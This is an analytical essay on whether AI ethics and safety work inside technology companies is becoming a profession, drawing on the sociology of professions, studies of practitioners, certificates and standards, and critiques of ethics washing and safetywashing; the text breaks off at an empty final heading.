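# How the professionalization of AI ethics and safety work affects its influence inside companies

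## What is a profession, and what would authority inside a company look like?

Technology companies employ AI ethics and AI safety staff to find and reduce the harm their AI products may do. Companies began hiring these staff in large numbers around 2018, and the occupation now has its own job titles, departments, courses and certificates. Sociologists call this process professionalization. It gave doctors and lawyers control over their own work and some control over what other people may do. Observers disagree about whether anything similar is happening inside AI companies. Some expect professional standing to give ethics and safety staff a real say over what a company builds and releases. Others suspect that companies mostly want to look responsible, a charge known as ethics washing.

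Three jobs show what the work involves. A fairness engineer measures whether a product works worse for some groups of people than others. If a system for ranking job applicants scores women below equally qualified men, the engineer looks for the cause and tries to fix it. A responsible AI programme manager runs the review process for such work. The manager keeps the list of products due for review, chases engineers for documentation, and brings in lawyers or researchers for hard cases. A dangerous-capability researcher tries to get a new model, before its release, to do things that would be disastrous if misused, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and reports how much it could do. The first two jobs belong to what companies call responsible AI, which deals with fairness, transparency and accountability. The third belongs to AI safety, which deals with severe misuse and with models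 that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

Responsible AI jobs grew out of the "techlash", a word the *Financial Times* used to sum up 2018, when public opinion turned against large technology firms. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did or had done this work at technology companies, found that they had titles such as "Researcher", "Engineer" and "Program Manager". Some worked in dedicated responsible AI teams, others in teams that police content or protect elections. All but one of the 25 had a graduate degree. Among more senior roles, *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) lists directors, who set the strategy for adopting ethics principles across a company, and policy specialists, who interpret the law and deal with policymakers. It also reports that future employers and would-be AI ethicists did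 not know what function the jobs served or what skills they required. OpenAI and DeepMind employed safety researchers by 2016, but dangerous-capability testing, which examines models for severe misuse, became a regular job only around 2023, when OpenAI announced a team for it called Preparedness.

### Four accounts of what a profession is

The oldest approach defines a profession by a list of traits: specialised knowledge, long training, an entry examination or licence, an association, a code of ethics, and an ideal of service to clients or the public. The sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, studied the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full-time. A training school opens, and universities eventually take over the training. Practitioners form an association, which campaigns for legal protection,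 usually a licence. A formal code of ethics comes last.

Wilensky meant this as a warning against the fashionable idea that all skilled work was turning professional. In a short commentary in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) said the article's main theme was its prediction that very few occupations would reach the authority of the established professions. Other scholars had cited it far more often for its summary of accepted ideas about professionalism and its measures of how professionals see their role than for the point he thought most original, about the kind of knowledge that can support a claim to exclusive control. If the knowledge is too general and vague, laypeople feel they already have it, and if it is too narrow and specific, it can be reduced to a routine. The successful professions fall in between, combining book learning with judgement that people pick up only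 under supervision.

AI staff seem vulnerable at both ends of that range. Every manager has views on what is fair, so a fairness specialist has to show that judging fairness takes expertise. A capability test presents the opposite problem, because once its author has written it down as a fixed set of tasks, any engineer, or a program, can run it.

The trait list describes what professions have but doesn't explain why anyone defers to them. A few dozen people can found an association and publish a code of ethics within a year, and their employers can ignore both.

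Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), asked what the traits of a profession are for. Larson's answer was the "professional project", a collective effort to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Buyers cannot inspect a service in advance, so professions standardised the sellers through common training and examinations. The public could then recognise practitioners as a type, and the group could shut everyone else out of the market. On this view, a licence is primarily a means of controlling the market, though it may also benefit the public.

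A project of this kind depends on practitioners having something to withhold. Patients who want a prescription must go to someone with the legal right to write one, but a company that wants a fairness review can hire an engineer without any certificate or leave the post empty. The firms that buy this work are also the ones whose products it examines, which makes it harder for practitioners to bargain.

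Eliot Freidson, who studied American medicine, treated control over work as central to a profession. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* summarises his argument that medicine became dominant by controlling the terms of its own work and keeping outsiders from interfering, and that it owed this autonomy to institutional arrangements, since technical skill alone does not produce it. The article also adopts a distinction between professional autonomy, which is a profession's control over its own work, and professional authority, which is its dominance over the whole field in which it works. Inside a company, a person can have full autonomy without any authority. A dangerous-capability researcher may choose every test, write the findings without interference and publish them under their own name, and still have no say in whether the model is released. A company gives up little by granting this kind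 of autonomy, and outsiders can easily mistake it for power.

Wilensky's sequence, Larson's project and Freidson's autonomy all describe occupations one at a time. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) examines how occupations compete for jurisdiction, an accepted claim to handle a certain kind of problem. Abbott had already argued in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a paper on American and English lawyers, that competition over work is the decisive fact in the history of professions. Psychotherapists, for example, now handle personal troubles that clergy once handled. AI ethics staff entered a field in which lawyers, privacy officers, security engineers and product managers already had claims to parts of the same problems.

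Expert work, for Abbott, has three steps, which *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* gives under their medical names of diagnosis, inference and treatment. Take the system that ranks job applicants:

- Diagnosis classifies the problem. The specialist decides that the low scores for women are a case of discrimination and not, say, random error from a small sample.
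- Inference reasons from the classification to a remedy when the link is not obvious. Perhaps the model learned from past hiring decisions that were themselves biased, in which case collecting more of the same records will not help.
- Treatment acts on the case. Someone retrains the model, changes the cut-off score or withdraws the product.

An occupation with full jurisdiction holds all three. The people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* could usually diagnose a problem and recommend a remedy, but they depended on others to put the remedy into the product. In Abbott's terms, they lacked the part of jurisdiction that changes what users get.

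Occupations press their claims in three arenas: the law, public opinion and the workplace. A claim can succeed in one and fail in another. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, a review that uses Abbott's framework, notes that a growing number of countries legally permit nurses to prescribe, but that what nurses do in practice varies considerably, even within a single country. Hospital routine can limit the authority that the law grants. For AI staff, the gap may be between public opinion and the workplace, with newspaper readers assuming that a company's ethics team decides what is safe to release and the company's product managers assuming it does not.

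Most contests end without an outright winner. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, describes the range of possible outcomes, which Abbott called settlements. In some, a single profession has exclusive control. In others, one profession works under another, as nurses long did under doctors, or two professions divide the work by type of client or task. Abbott also described an advisory settlement, in which one group may interpret or comment on another's work but leaves that group in charge. For example, a hospital chaplain can tell a surgeon what an operation would mean to a religious family, but the surgeon decides whether to operate.

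*An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, also about health care, reduces jurisdiction to two questions, "who does what" and "who says you have to". The distinction is useful for AI staff because a company can settle the first question generously without ever raising the second. Everyone may accept that the fairness engineer runs the fairness test, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can oblige the product team (the engineers and managers who build the product and are judged on releasing it) to wait for the result.

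*The system of professions*, a review that shares its title with Abbott's book, praises the book but objects that its theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighing them, so it can predict where a contest will break out but not who will win. The theory still describes the position of AI staff better than the other three accounts do, because it includes the people those staff contend with.

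### Professionals with one employer

A doctor in independent practice has hundreds of patients and does not depend on any one of them for income, but a fairness engineer's only client is the employer. The employer pays the salary, assigns the projects, can end the job, and makes the product that the engineer is supposed to criticise.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. Doctors owe their patients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another person's interests first, and by some accounts they must take the patient's side against the hospital. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Developers may never meet the people their systems affect, and they have no duty to put those people's interests first. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Strictly, an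 ordinary employee owes loyalty to the company itself, but this makes no practical difference to a user whose interests conflict with the company's.

Many doctors and lawyers also draw salaries, and hospitals have budgets to balance. Mittelstadt called the likeness to companies superficial, because strict regulation protects patients from that pressure. A doctor's licence also belongs to the doctor personally, and a body outside the hospital can take it away. A manager who orders a doctor to do something improper is therefore asking the doctor to risk a career, and cannot give the task to someone unlicensed instead. In-house lawyers are perhaps the nearest comparison for AI staff, since they have one client and one salary, but they also answer to a bar association with its own rules. AI staff differ mainly in having no such outside body, so their salaries are only part of the explanation.

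Mittelstadt was writing about AI developers in general. Staff hired to reduce harm are in a somewhat better position than an ordinary engineer, since raising problems is part of their job. But Wilensky's data suggested that bureaucracy weakens a profession's ideal of service more than it threatens its autonomy. If that holds for AI companies, a gradual change in what testers regard as a good enough result is a bigger concern than an executive forbidding a test.

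### Authority, influence and a scale of five steps

Authority is a formal right to decide, approve or block something, while influence is changing someone else's decision without that right. The interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had mostly friendly colleagues who said they wanted to help. But the interviewees lacked backing from the leadership, in both authority and resources, so they worked by persuasion. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs", after a term in organisational sociology for people who try to establish new practices from within.

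Silicon Valley firms tend to have flat hierarchies, and people there normally reach decisions by persuading one another. But when an ethics specialist fails to persuade a product team, the team's launch goes ahead as scheduled unless someone stops it, and the specialist has no other way to do so.

How much formal standing a specialist has is a matter of degree, and five steps cover most of the range.

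| Step | What the rule gives the specialist | What the product team can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. May be consulted | A chance to give an opinion, if the product team asks for one | Not ask |
| 2. Must be consulted | A hearing before each release | Listen, then release anyway |
| 3. Can escalate | A right to take a disagreement to a senior executive or the board | Argue its own case there, and release if it wins |
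| 4. Must sign off | A rule that nothing goes out without this person's or team's approval | Press for approval, or ask executives to change the rule or the person |
| 5. Can block, and has protection from dismissal for it | A refusal that stands, from someone who keeps the job afterwards | Fix the product or drop it |

Suppose a fairness engineer finds, a week before launch, that the applicant-ranking system marks down women. If consulting the engineer were optional, the engineer might never have seen the system. If consultation is required, the engineer will have put the finding in writing, but the team may file it and ship the product anyway. An engineer with a right to escalate can make a vice-president choose between keeping the launch date and fixing the problem. The executive still makes the decision, but can no longer claim ignorance after seeing the evidence. Only a sign-off right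 lets the engineer hold the launch.

Authority therefore begins at sign-off. The first three steps, up to and including escalation, give a specialist influence through increasingly good opportunities to persuade. Abbott's advisory settlement covers all three.

Protection from dismissal needs its own step because a company that can replace a reluctant signatory with a willing one will eventually get the signature. A company can grant the first four steps by internal rule and withdraw them the same way. Real protection generally has to come from something the company does not control, such as a statute, a regulator or a professional body, though an employment contract or a direct line to independent directors may provide part of it.

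The scale records formal rights, which can overstate or understate a specialist's influence. A researcher on the bottom step may be able to stop a release because the chief executive trusts them. A reviewer with a sign-off right may have approved everything for four years, either because they approve products without proper scrutiny or because product teams fix faults before the review. Measuring influence therefore requires evidence that the specialist changed a particular decision, as well as knowledge of the formal rule. A right to block one minor product, or to see a model only after the company has announced its release date, gives less influence than its place on the scale suggests. A single company may also put its dangerous-capability researchers on one step and its fairness engineers on another.

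### Decoupling

A company can write any of the five steps into its policies and then not follow them. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as safety departments, partly because investors, courts and the public expect them to. A structure adopted for that reason can last for years with little effect on daily work.

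Schools are the standard example. If a head teacher announces a new method for teaching reading and the school puts it in its prospectus, but the teachers carry on as before, there is a gap between policy and practice. In another school, every teacher adopts the method faithfully and the children read no better than they did. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), called this a gap between means and ends and argued that it had become the more common and more consequential of the two. As demands for transparency grow, an organisation runs a greater risk of exposure if it ignores its own policy than if it follows one that doesn't work, because it can then show records of having followed it.

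An AI company's policy might require a fairness review for every product. If teams launch products without one, there is a gap between policy and practice. If every team completes the review but the products treat people just as they would have without it, there is a gap between means and ends. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, we should expect the second gap in this field, for reasons it takes from Bromley and Powell: results are hard to measure, insiders are promoting a cause that comes from outside, and outside pressures conflict. Bromley and Powell also wrote that this gap leads to more complicated internal structures, endless reform, and the diversion of resources from the organisation's main goals. A growing ethics department that introduces a new review procedure every year fits that description, but it could also be slowly getting better at its job.

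Meyer and Rowan also argued that one way organisations avoid inspection is by handing tasks to professionals. Once a qualified person is in charge, managers and outsiders tend to assume that the work is being done well and stop checking it. A better-credentialed AI ethics team could therefore attract less scrutiny than an amateur one, even if it had no more power to stop anything. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. A professional who is trusted is also committed to deserving that trust, and they thought that much of the real work in such organisations gets done because people try, informally, to meet the expectations that the formal structure creates.

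## How far has AI ethics and safety work become a profession?

By Wilensky's list, responsible AI work is about halfway to being a profession. People do it full-time, they can take courses in it and an association's exam, and since August 2026 a European standard has set out what an AI ethicist should know. Computing associations have had codes of ethics for decades. But nobody needs a licence to do the work, and no professional body can bar anyone from it. AI safety research also has full-time jobs, but no licence and no exam that employers generally recognise.

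### From volunteers to job titles

The fullest evidence about these jobs comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of how people in industry do responsible AI work. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations from there. Only two of the studies date from 2019, compared with 49 from 2024. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28, workshops in 26 and controlled experiments in only two.

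The review therefore rests mostly on what practitioners told researchers about their own work. These accounts are good evidence of whether a job or procedure exists, but much weaker evidence of whether it changed a product. Five of the nine authors worked at Microsoft, which employs such practitioners, though they list many complaints about employers.

In the earlier studies, responsible AI work usually began with a volunteer, often an engineer who cared about the subject. Studies from 2023 onwards describe people whose job titles reflect this work, including responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Deng and colleagues traced the change through the three tasks researchers had studied most.

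Fairness testing is one example. Many early interviewees had never tested a product for fairness. Some found a bias by chance or began checking after talking with a colleague, and some had instructions to deal with public scandals rather than look for harmful bias. Later interviewees described in-house testing procedures run by specialists. Some teams now check the training data for bias while they are still deciding what problem the product should solve.

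Teams also work on explainability, which means giving people an understandable account of why a model produced a particular output. Before 2022, team members mostly improvised this work. By 2025, practitioners in Germany were describing formal requirements from regulators, clients and their own companies' policies. Designers and programme managers often coordinate the work and tell engineers what users find confusing.

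The last is documentation, the record of how a team built and tested a system. Between 2018 and 2022 these records were often missing, and teams struggled to explain one another's results. More recently, some companies have made good documentation a performance target for employees. That probably matters more than a new job title, since people tend to do what their employer measures. But it may also teach employees to treat documentation as a matter of filling in forms, a concern practitioners raised with researchers.

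These comparisons over time are weak because the early and late studies mostly questioned different people at different companies. By 2024, a researcher could also search for people with "responsible AI" in their title, who were likely to have a procedure to describe. One study avoids this problem because its author, Vaast, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important, so the change is probably real, although it is a change in how people saw the subject.

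Support from employers has not kept up. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 studies reported companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff, and their designers and policy specialists often lacked job security. Specialists worked to the product team's timetable, which could leave them time for only a superficial check. Startups were worse off than large firms. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination law already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. This is the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

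The review also contains little about AI safety staff. Most of the studies dealt with older systems that sort or predict, and Deng and colleagues wrote that researchers still need to find out how the work is done at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

### Expertise

A profession needs specialised knowledge, which in fairness testing could be the ability to interpret the results. Free software can calculate a dozen measures of bias, but they can contradict one another.

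Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and a system selects exactly those 90 people. The system passes a measure called equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified people in each group are selected, because the rate is 100% for both. Another measure, disparate impact, compares how often all applicants in each group are selected. The system selected 60% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of one half, which would fail the four-fifths rule of thumb that American regulators use. Software can't determine which measure suits the case. Someone has to ask why fewer of the women counted as qualified, and whether the definition of "qualified" was fair.

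Judgement of this kind falls in the middle ground that Wilensky thought could support a profession. But more than 120 studies in the review reported that even staff with responsible AI duties lacked training or expertise. In several, practitioners who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between the two measures above. In another, many ran every measure the software offered without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify the model. Generative AI has made fairness harder to measure, because a system that writes text does not produce a simple list of accepted and rejected applicants to compare.

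### A certificate and a European standard

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a membership body for people who work in data protection. It started a training programme in 2023 and in March 2024 launched an exam for a new certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP (IAPP, 2024). "Governance" here means the rules, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI.

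Anyone may sit the examination. According to Training Camp, a company that prepares candidates for it, the test has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count towards the score, and about 30% of the test uses scenarios. Candidates have two hours and 45 minutes, including a break. They need to know the European Union's AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. Tech Jack Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification*, a careers guide promoting the certificate, puts the fee at $799 and the number of holders at about 4,000 worldwide. Given the source, the number of holders is a rough figure.

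IAPP's page advertising the certificate, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, says the credential shows a person "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) claims only "a fundamental understanding". Only the study guide's claim is believable, because a multiple-choice exam can show that someone knows what the AI Act requires of a recruitment system, but not that they would spot the problem in a real one or that anyone at their company would listen.

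The recommended background is in privacy, compliance, risk or AI, so for many holders the certificate probably extends an existing career. For example, Agugoesi (2025), a privacy specialist with a law degree, says in *The Essential AIGP Certification Study Guide for Privacy Teams* that the AIGP was a natural place to start after other IAPP certificates because the materials and exam style were familiar.

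Europe has instead written a standard for what an AI ethicist should be able to do. Work began in June 2023, according to *Competence requirements for AI ethicists professionals*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The result, EN 18274, came into force as an Estonian standard on 17 August 2026. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), lists no European directive or regulation behind it, so a company can ignore the standard without breaking the law.

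*Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (CEN, 2025), a draft that the European Committee for Standardization released for comment, named eleven competences. Five concern governance, such as training colleagues, managing resources and telling an ethical concern from a legal one. The other six concern the life of an AI system and include impact assessment, auditing, ethical reasoning and mediation between people who disagree. Ethicists would have to demonstrate each competence through qualifications, experience and the ability to do the task, but CEN set no levels of proficiency. CEN intended the document as the basis for a certification scheme. The published version appears to keep the same framework of knowledge, skills and attitudes, judging by the scope given by BSI (2026), the British standards body.

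Under the draft, AI ethicists "serve primarily as advisors" and the organisation's leadership makes the final ethical decisions. An internal committee, not ethicists alone, should handle moral deliberation. The draft required a contract that secures the independence an ethicist needs, which might have moved the job towards the top of the five-step scale. But it also left organisations "complete discretion" over the ethicist's responsibilities. An employer could therefore comply with the draft and still let its product teams decide whether to consult the ethicist.

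In *Who is an AI Ethicist?*, Cocchiaro and Morley (2024) compared AI ethicists with hospital ethics consultants, who can already earn a dedicated certificate in the United States. They thought associations and certificates could make AI ethicists more credible, but put as much weight on independence and freedom from conflicts of interest, since an ethicist who cannot criticise the employer is mainly for show. In practice, neither the AIGP nor the standard gives an ethicist the freedom to do so.

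### Does a code of ethics change what people do?

Codes of ethics are the oldest of these marks in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, adopted one in 1972 and revised it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changed people's ethical decisions.

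Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11, among either students or professionals.

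Some of the situations left little room for a code to help. In one, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. All 29 students who saw the code chose not to copy the data, as did 33 of the 34 who didn't see it. The groups were also small enough to miss a modest effect. But *Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 225 students and professionals, which presented the code in a multimedia format and again found no measurable effect.

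McNamara and colleagues did notice one difference. A question described software that cheats an inspection, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they cut their emissions only during testing. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the software, while the other students were more likely to be willing. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who knew may simply have been more careful. Still, the result fits the common view that people learn more from a case than from a list of principles.

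Both trials measured what people said they would do, whereas *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined what engineers built. About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then checked 8.2 million of the programs' predictions. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked harder when they had it. If the same holds inside companies, a fairness specialist who controls the data, or the budget for collecting it, will do more good than one who circulates a code of ethics.

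In medicine and law, though, a professional body can use its code to discipline practitioners. Nobody needs to belong to the ACM to write software, so the association's harshest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled member can go on working. The two trials tested only the effect of reading the code, and for most developers the code is only something to read.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

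This lack of enforcement was part of a wider argument by Mittelstadt. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance was misleading, because principles work in medicine partly because of supports that AI development lacks.

Besides their fiduciary duty, doctors have a common aim, the patient's health. They may disagree about what health is, but the common aim makes ethical decisions something they work out together. An AI system's builders, its buyers and the people it is used to judge may want incompatible things, so they compete over ethical decisions.

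Medicine has also had a long history as a profession to learn from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study. AI developers come from several disciplines and share no such history. When one of their systems does harm, the harm is hard to trace to one person's decision.

Medicine also has methods for putting its principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors review one another's cases, so over time a principle becomes a set of precedents. A developer told to "be fair" has no such help. Somebody has to choose a definition of fairness, then a measure, then a cut-off score, and each choice needs its own justification, even if everyone agrees on the word "fair". Finally, medicine holds people to account through professional bodies and the law.

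Some of this is now out of date, since the review by Deng and colleagues shows companies turning principles into routine tests and records, which was much less common in 2019. Medicine also had to build its institutions, often after a scandal, so AI development may lack them only because it is a young field. Mittelstadt acknowledged that it could acquire stronger standards, though not easily.

That reply is strongest on history and only partly addresses methods. Mittelstadt's complaint was that AI development lacked *proven* methods, and a procedure can become routine without anyone showing that it makes products fairer. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, so the proof is still mostly missing. The reply is weak on legal duties and accountability, because no certificate or job title creates a duty to the people a system affects.

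AI safety staff can more easily get agreement on what to prevent. People disagree in good faith about what is fair, but hardly anyone thinks a model should help make a biological weapon. They do disagree about how much help is too much and how small a risk must be to be acceptable, and there are few precedents for those questions either.

### Certificates and scarce skill

Governance staff can point to a certificate, while AI safety researchers rely more on their skills and publications. This gives the two groups different bargaining power.

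A certificate helps a manager choose among candidates they don't know. But anyone can sit the AIGP, so a company that falls out with one holder can hire another, or pay for one of its lawyers to take it. In Larson's terms, the holders have little to withhold. That would change if the law reserved some of the work for them. IAPP drew a comparison with privacy work in an appeal for an AI governance profession, written while the AI Act was still in draft. It said that demand for privacy staff had grown enormously once regulators made organisations appoint qualified people, and it expected a need for hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals. IAPP sells the training, so it has an interest in that forecast, but the history of privacy work does suggest that legal demand can build a profession faster than persuasion can.

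Researchers who can find out what a new model is capable of have scarce skills. These are much the same skills needed to build the model, and rival companies want them too. Employers have a reason to keep these researchers happy, and may give them computing time and freedom to publish, or take their objections more seriously.

The employer can weaken this position by using the same skills elsewhere. A good safety researcher can usually also make models more capable, which earns money sooner. Deng and colleagues found that companies often assigned software engineers and data scientists to the main product, leaving few for responsible AI work such as testing fairness or explainability. Scarcity also protects researchers only as individuals. Without an association or a common rule about what its members will refuse to do, each researcher bargains alone, and one who leaves over a disputed release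 may have a successor willing to approve it. Even colleagues who respect a researcher's technical skill and accept every number in a safety report may still think the release is worth the risk.

### Rival claims to the same problem

The occupations that compete for jurisdiction over AI would each see something different in the system for ranking job applicants.

| Occupation | What it sees | What it might recommend | What supports its claim |
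|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Possible unlawful discrimination | A change that reduces the legal risk | A licence to practise law |
| Privacy officer | Use of applicants' personal data | Limits on what the company collects and keeps | Data protection law and privacy certificates |
| AI ethicist | A question of whether machines should rank people this way | An impact assessment, with applicants consulted | A voluntary European standard |
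| Machine-learning researcher | A measurable fault in the model | Better data or retraining | Research skill and publications |
| Security manager | A system that outsiders could tamper with | Access controls and monitoring | Security certificates |

These views can conflict. To test whether women score lower, the researcher needs to know which applicants are women, and the privacy officer may not want the company to hold that information. Deng and colleagues reported that limits on collecting and using demographic data constrain responsible AI work in finance.

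The occupations also draw their boundaries to their own advantage. IAPP listed organisational ethics, along with privacy, cybersecurity, risk management and compliance, among the fields whose members could retrain for AI governance. CEN's draft instead put every job with "responsible AI" in the title under AI ethics, and treated AI governance as a neighbouring occupation that shares some of the ethicist's competences. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers security managers a certificate of their own. According to InfosecTrain's *ISACA AAISM vs. IAPP AIGP*, holders must keep an established security qualification active, which restricts the certificate to people already qualified in security.

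So far, legal backing seems to help an occupation more than anything else. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank concerns about AI, privacy consistently came first, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to existing privacy law. Practitioners also told researchers that the threat of regulation helped them win support, particularly in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. An ethicist who wants a fairness test may do better to ask a lawyer to demand it, because the test is then more likely to happen. But the lawyer will probably decide what counts as passing, and a lawful product can still treat people badly.

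Lawyers and privacy officers have a weaker claim to dangerous-capability testing, because few of them could run the tests or judge whether they were run well. Biologists and security specialists have a stronger claim, because testers need their knowledge to tell whether a model's answer would help an attacker. The testers' closest rivals are probably the machine-learning researchers who built the model. They have the same training as the testers, can dispute a result on technical grounds, and usually want the model released.

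## What does the charge of ethics washing claim, and how could it be tested?

Outsiders can easily find out whether an AI company employs ethicists, but rarely whether they have changed a product. Many critics assume they have not. The blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2026) says that companies typically hire AI ethicists for "rubber-stamping their latest project" and refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits.

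The post accuses companies both of hiring ethicists for a bad reason and of ignoring them afterwards. Other critics add that ethics work helps companies to escape regulation. People often run these accusations together. ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, says that overstating a company's ethics may have "the effect - or intention" of delaying new laws. An effect and an intention need different evidence, so it helps to separate three claims:

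- Deception: companies hire ethics staff in order to mislead the public, regulators or their own employees.
- No effect: the staff change nothing, whatever the company intended.
- Weaker regulation: the presence of the staff makes new laws look less necessary.

Any of these can be true without the others. A company might hire an ethicist purely for publicity and get one who is good at the job. Another might hire one in good faith but provide no time or resources for the work. A third might have a team so effective that lawmakers see no need to act, then close the team a year later.

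### The main versions of the charge

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, was mostly concerned with weaker regulation. Wagner argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were treating ethics as the easy option, so ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". Wagner credited the word "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden's May 2018 conference talk.

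One of Wagner's examples was a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the panellist blamed the British government for that. Another was the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. Guidelines would turn rights into "potential" rights, which nobody could enforce in court.

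Wagner saw some use in ethics, and later wrote with Delacroix about how ethics and regulation could support each other. His 2018 essay has very little on whether ethics staff change products, so it is weak evidence for readers who cite it to show that these staff don't.

*Economies of Virtue* (Day, 2022), a summary of a reading group's discussion, quotes a journal article that makes a broader economic argument. In the article, Thao Phan, Jake Goldenfein, Monique Mann and Declan Kuch wrote that large technology companies had turned ethics into "a form of capital". A company gives a researcher money, a job title or access, and gets credibility in return. The researcher also gains some prestige, which may help with the next job or grant. Both benefit even if the company's products don't change.

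In *Economies of Virtue*, the introduction to a book, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) argued that ethics work keeps its value in this trade only if its effects on the business stay limited. They said researchers lose their jobs and status when their work threatens the business model, and gave Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, as an example. They also wrote that the new courses and credentials in AI ethics "only serve" the interests of the companies that critics had once targeted.

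If they are right, professionalization makes the problem worse, because a better-qualified ethicist gives the company more credibility to display. But "only" is too strong for the evidence they offer. A dismissal shows that a company will not tolerate some criticism, but it is little evidence about the value of the work the company does tolerate. That work might be trivial, or it might remove a great deal of discrimination from products whose profits never depended on discriminating. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that industry money had paid for much good, independent research.

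### Safetywashing

AI safety staff face a similar charge, called "safetywashing". Critics say that a company can use its safety researchers to recruit idealistic engineers and reassure governments while it builds the systems it warns about. All three claims about ethics washing apply to safety teams too. A safety team could be a deception, it could have no effect on releases, or its voluntary tests could lead lawmakers to think that compulsory ones are unnecessary.

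"Safetywashing" also has a technical meaning with no close equivalent in the argument about ethics. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared AI models' scores on safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with the models' general ability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better. A company could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

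This would be a gap between means and ends. A fairer test would compare models of similar general ability. Still, a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it is more capable is safer in that respect, so the correlation mainly casts doubt on whether the safety team deserves the credit.

### Bietti's reply

Some critics came to treat the word "ethics" as a trick. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, called this "ethics bashing" and said it rested on three misunderstandings: that ethics is just a communications strategy, that it is an alternative to politics, and that moral philosophy is too remote from practical problems to help with them. Bietti answered that moral philosophy is a way of examining such problems, including whether an industry should regulate itself. Anyone who says that a company's ethics board is a sham is making a moral judgement and needs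 reasons for it.

This reply offers ethics staff little support, because it defends moral reasoning rather than their jobs. In a longer version, published in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti concluded that many companies' internal efforts "largely remain a façade", though there were doubtless exceptions.

Bietti's main reason was that employees cannot follow an argument wherever it leads. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than Black people. An in-house ethicist may be free to recommend making it equally accurate for both groups, but not to ask whether the police should use such a system at all. Bietti thought moral inquiry restricted in this way loses much of its value.

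That test measures how free an ethicist is, but it does not reliably show whether the ethicist does any good. If a fairness engineer corrects a system that marks down women who apply for jobs, those women are better off even if nobody let the engineer question automated hiring.

The claim about deception is also too broad if it covers every company. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics.

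### Evidence of deception

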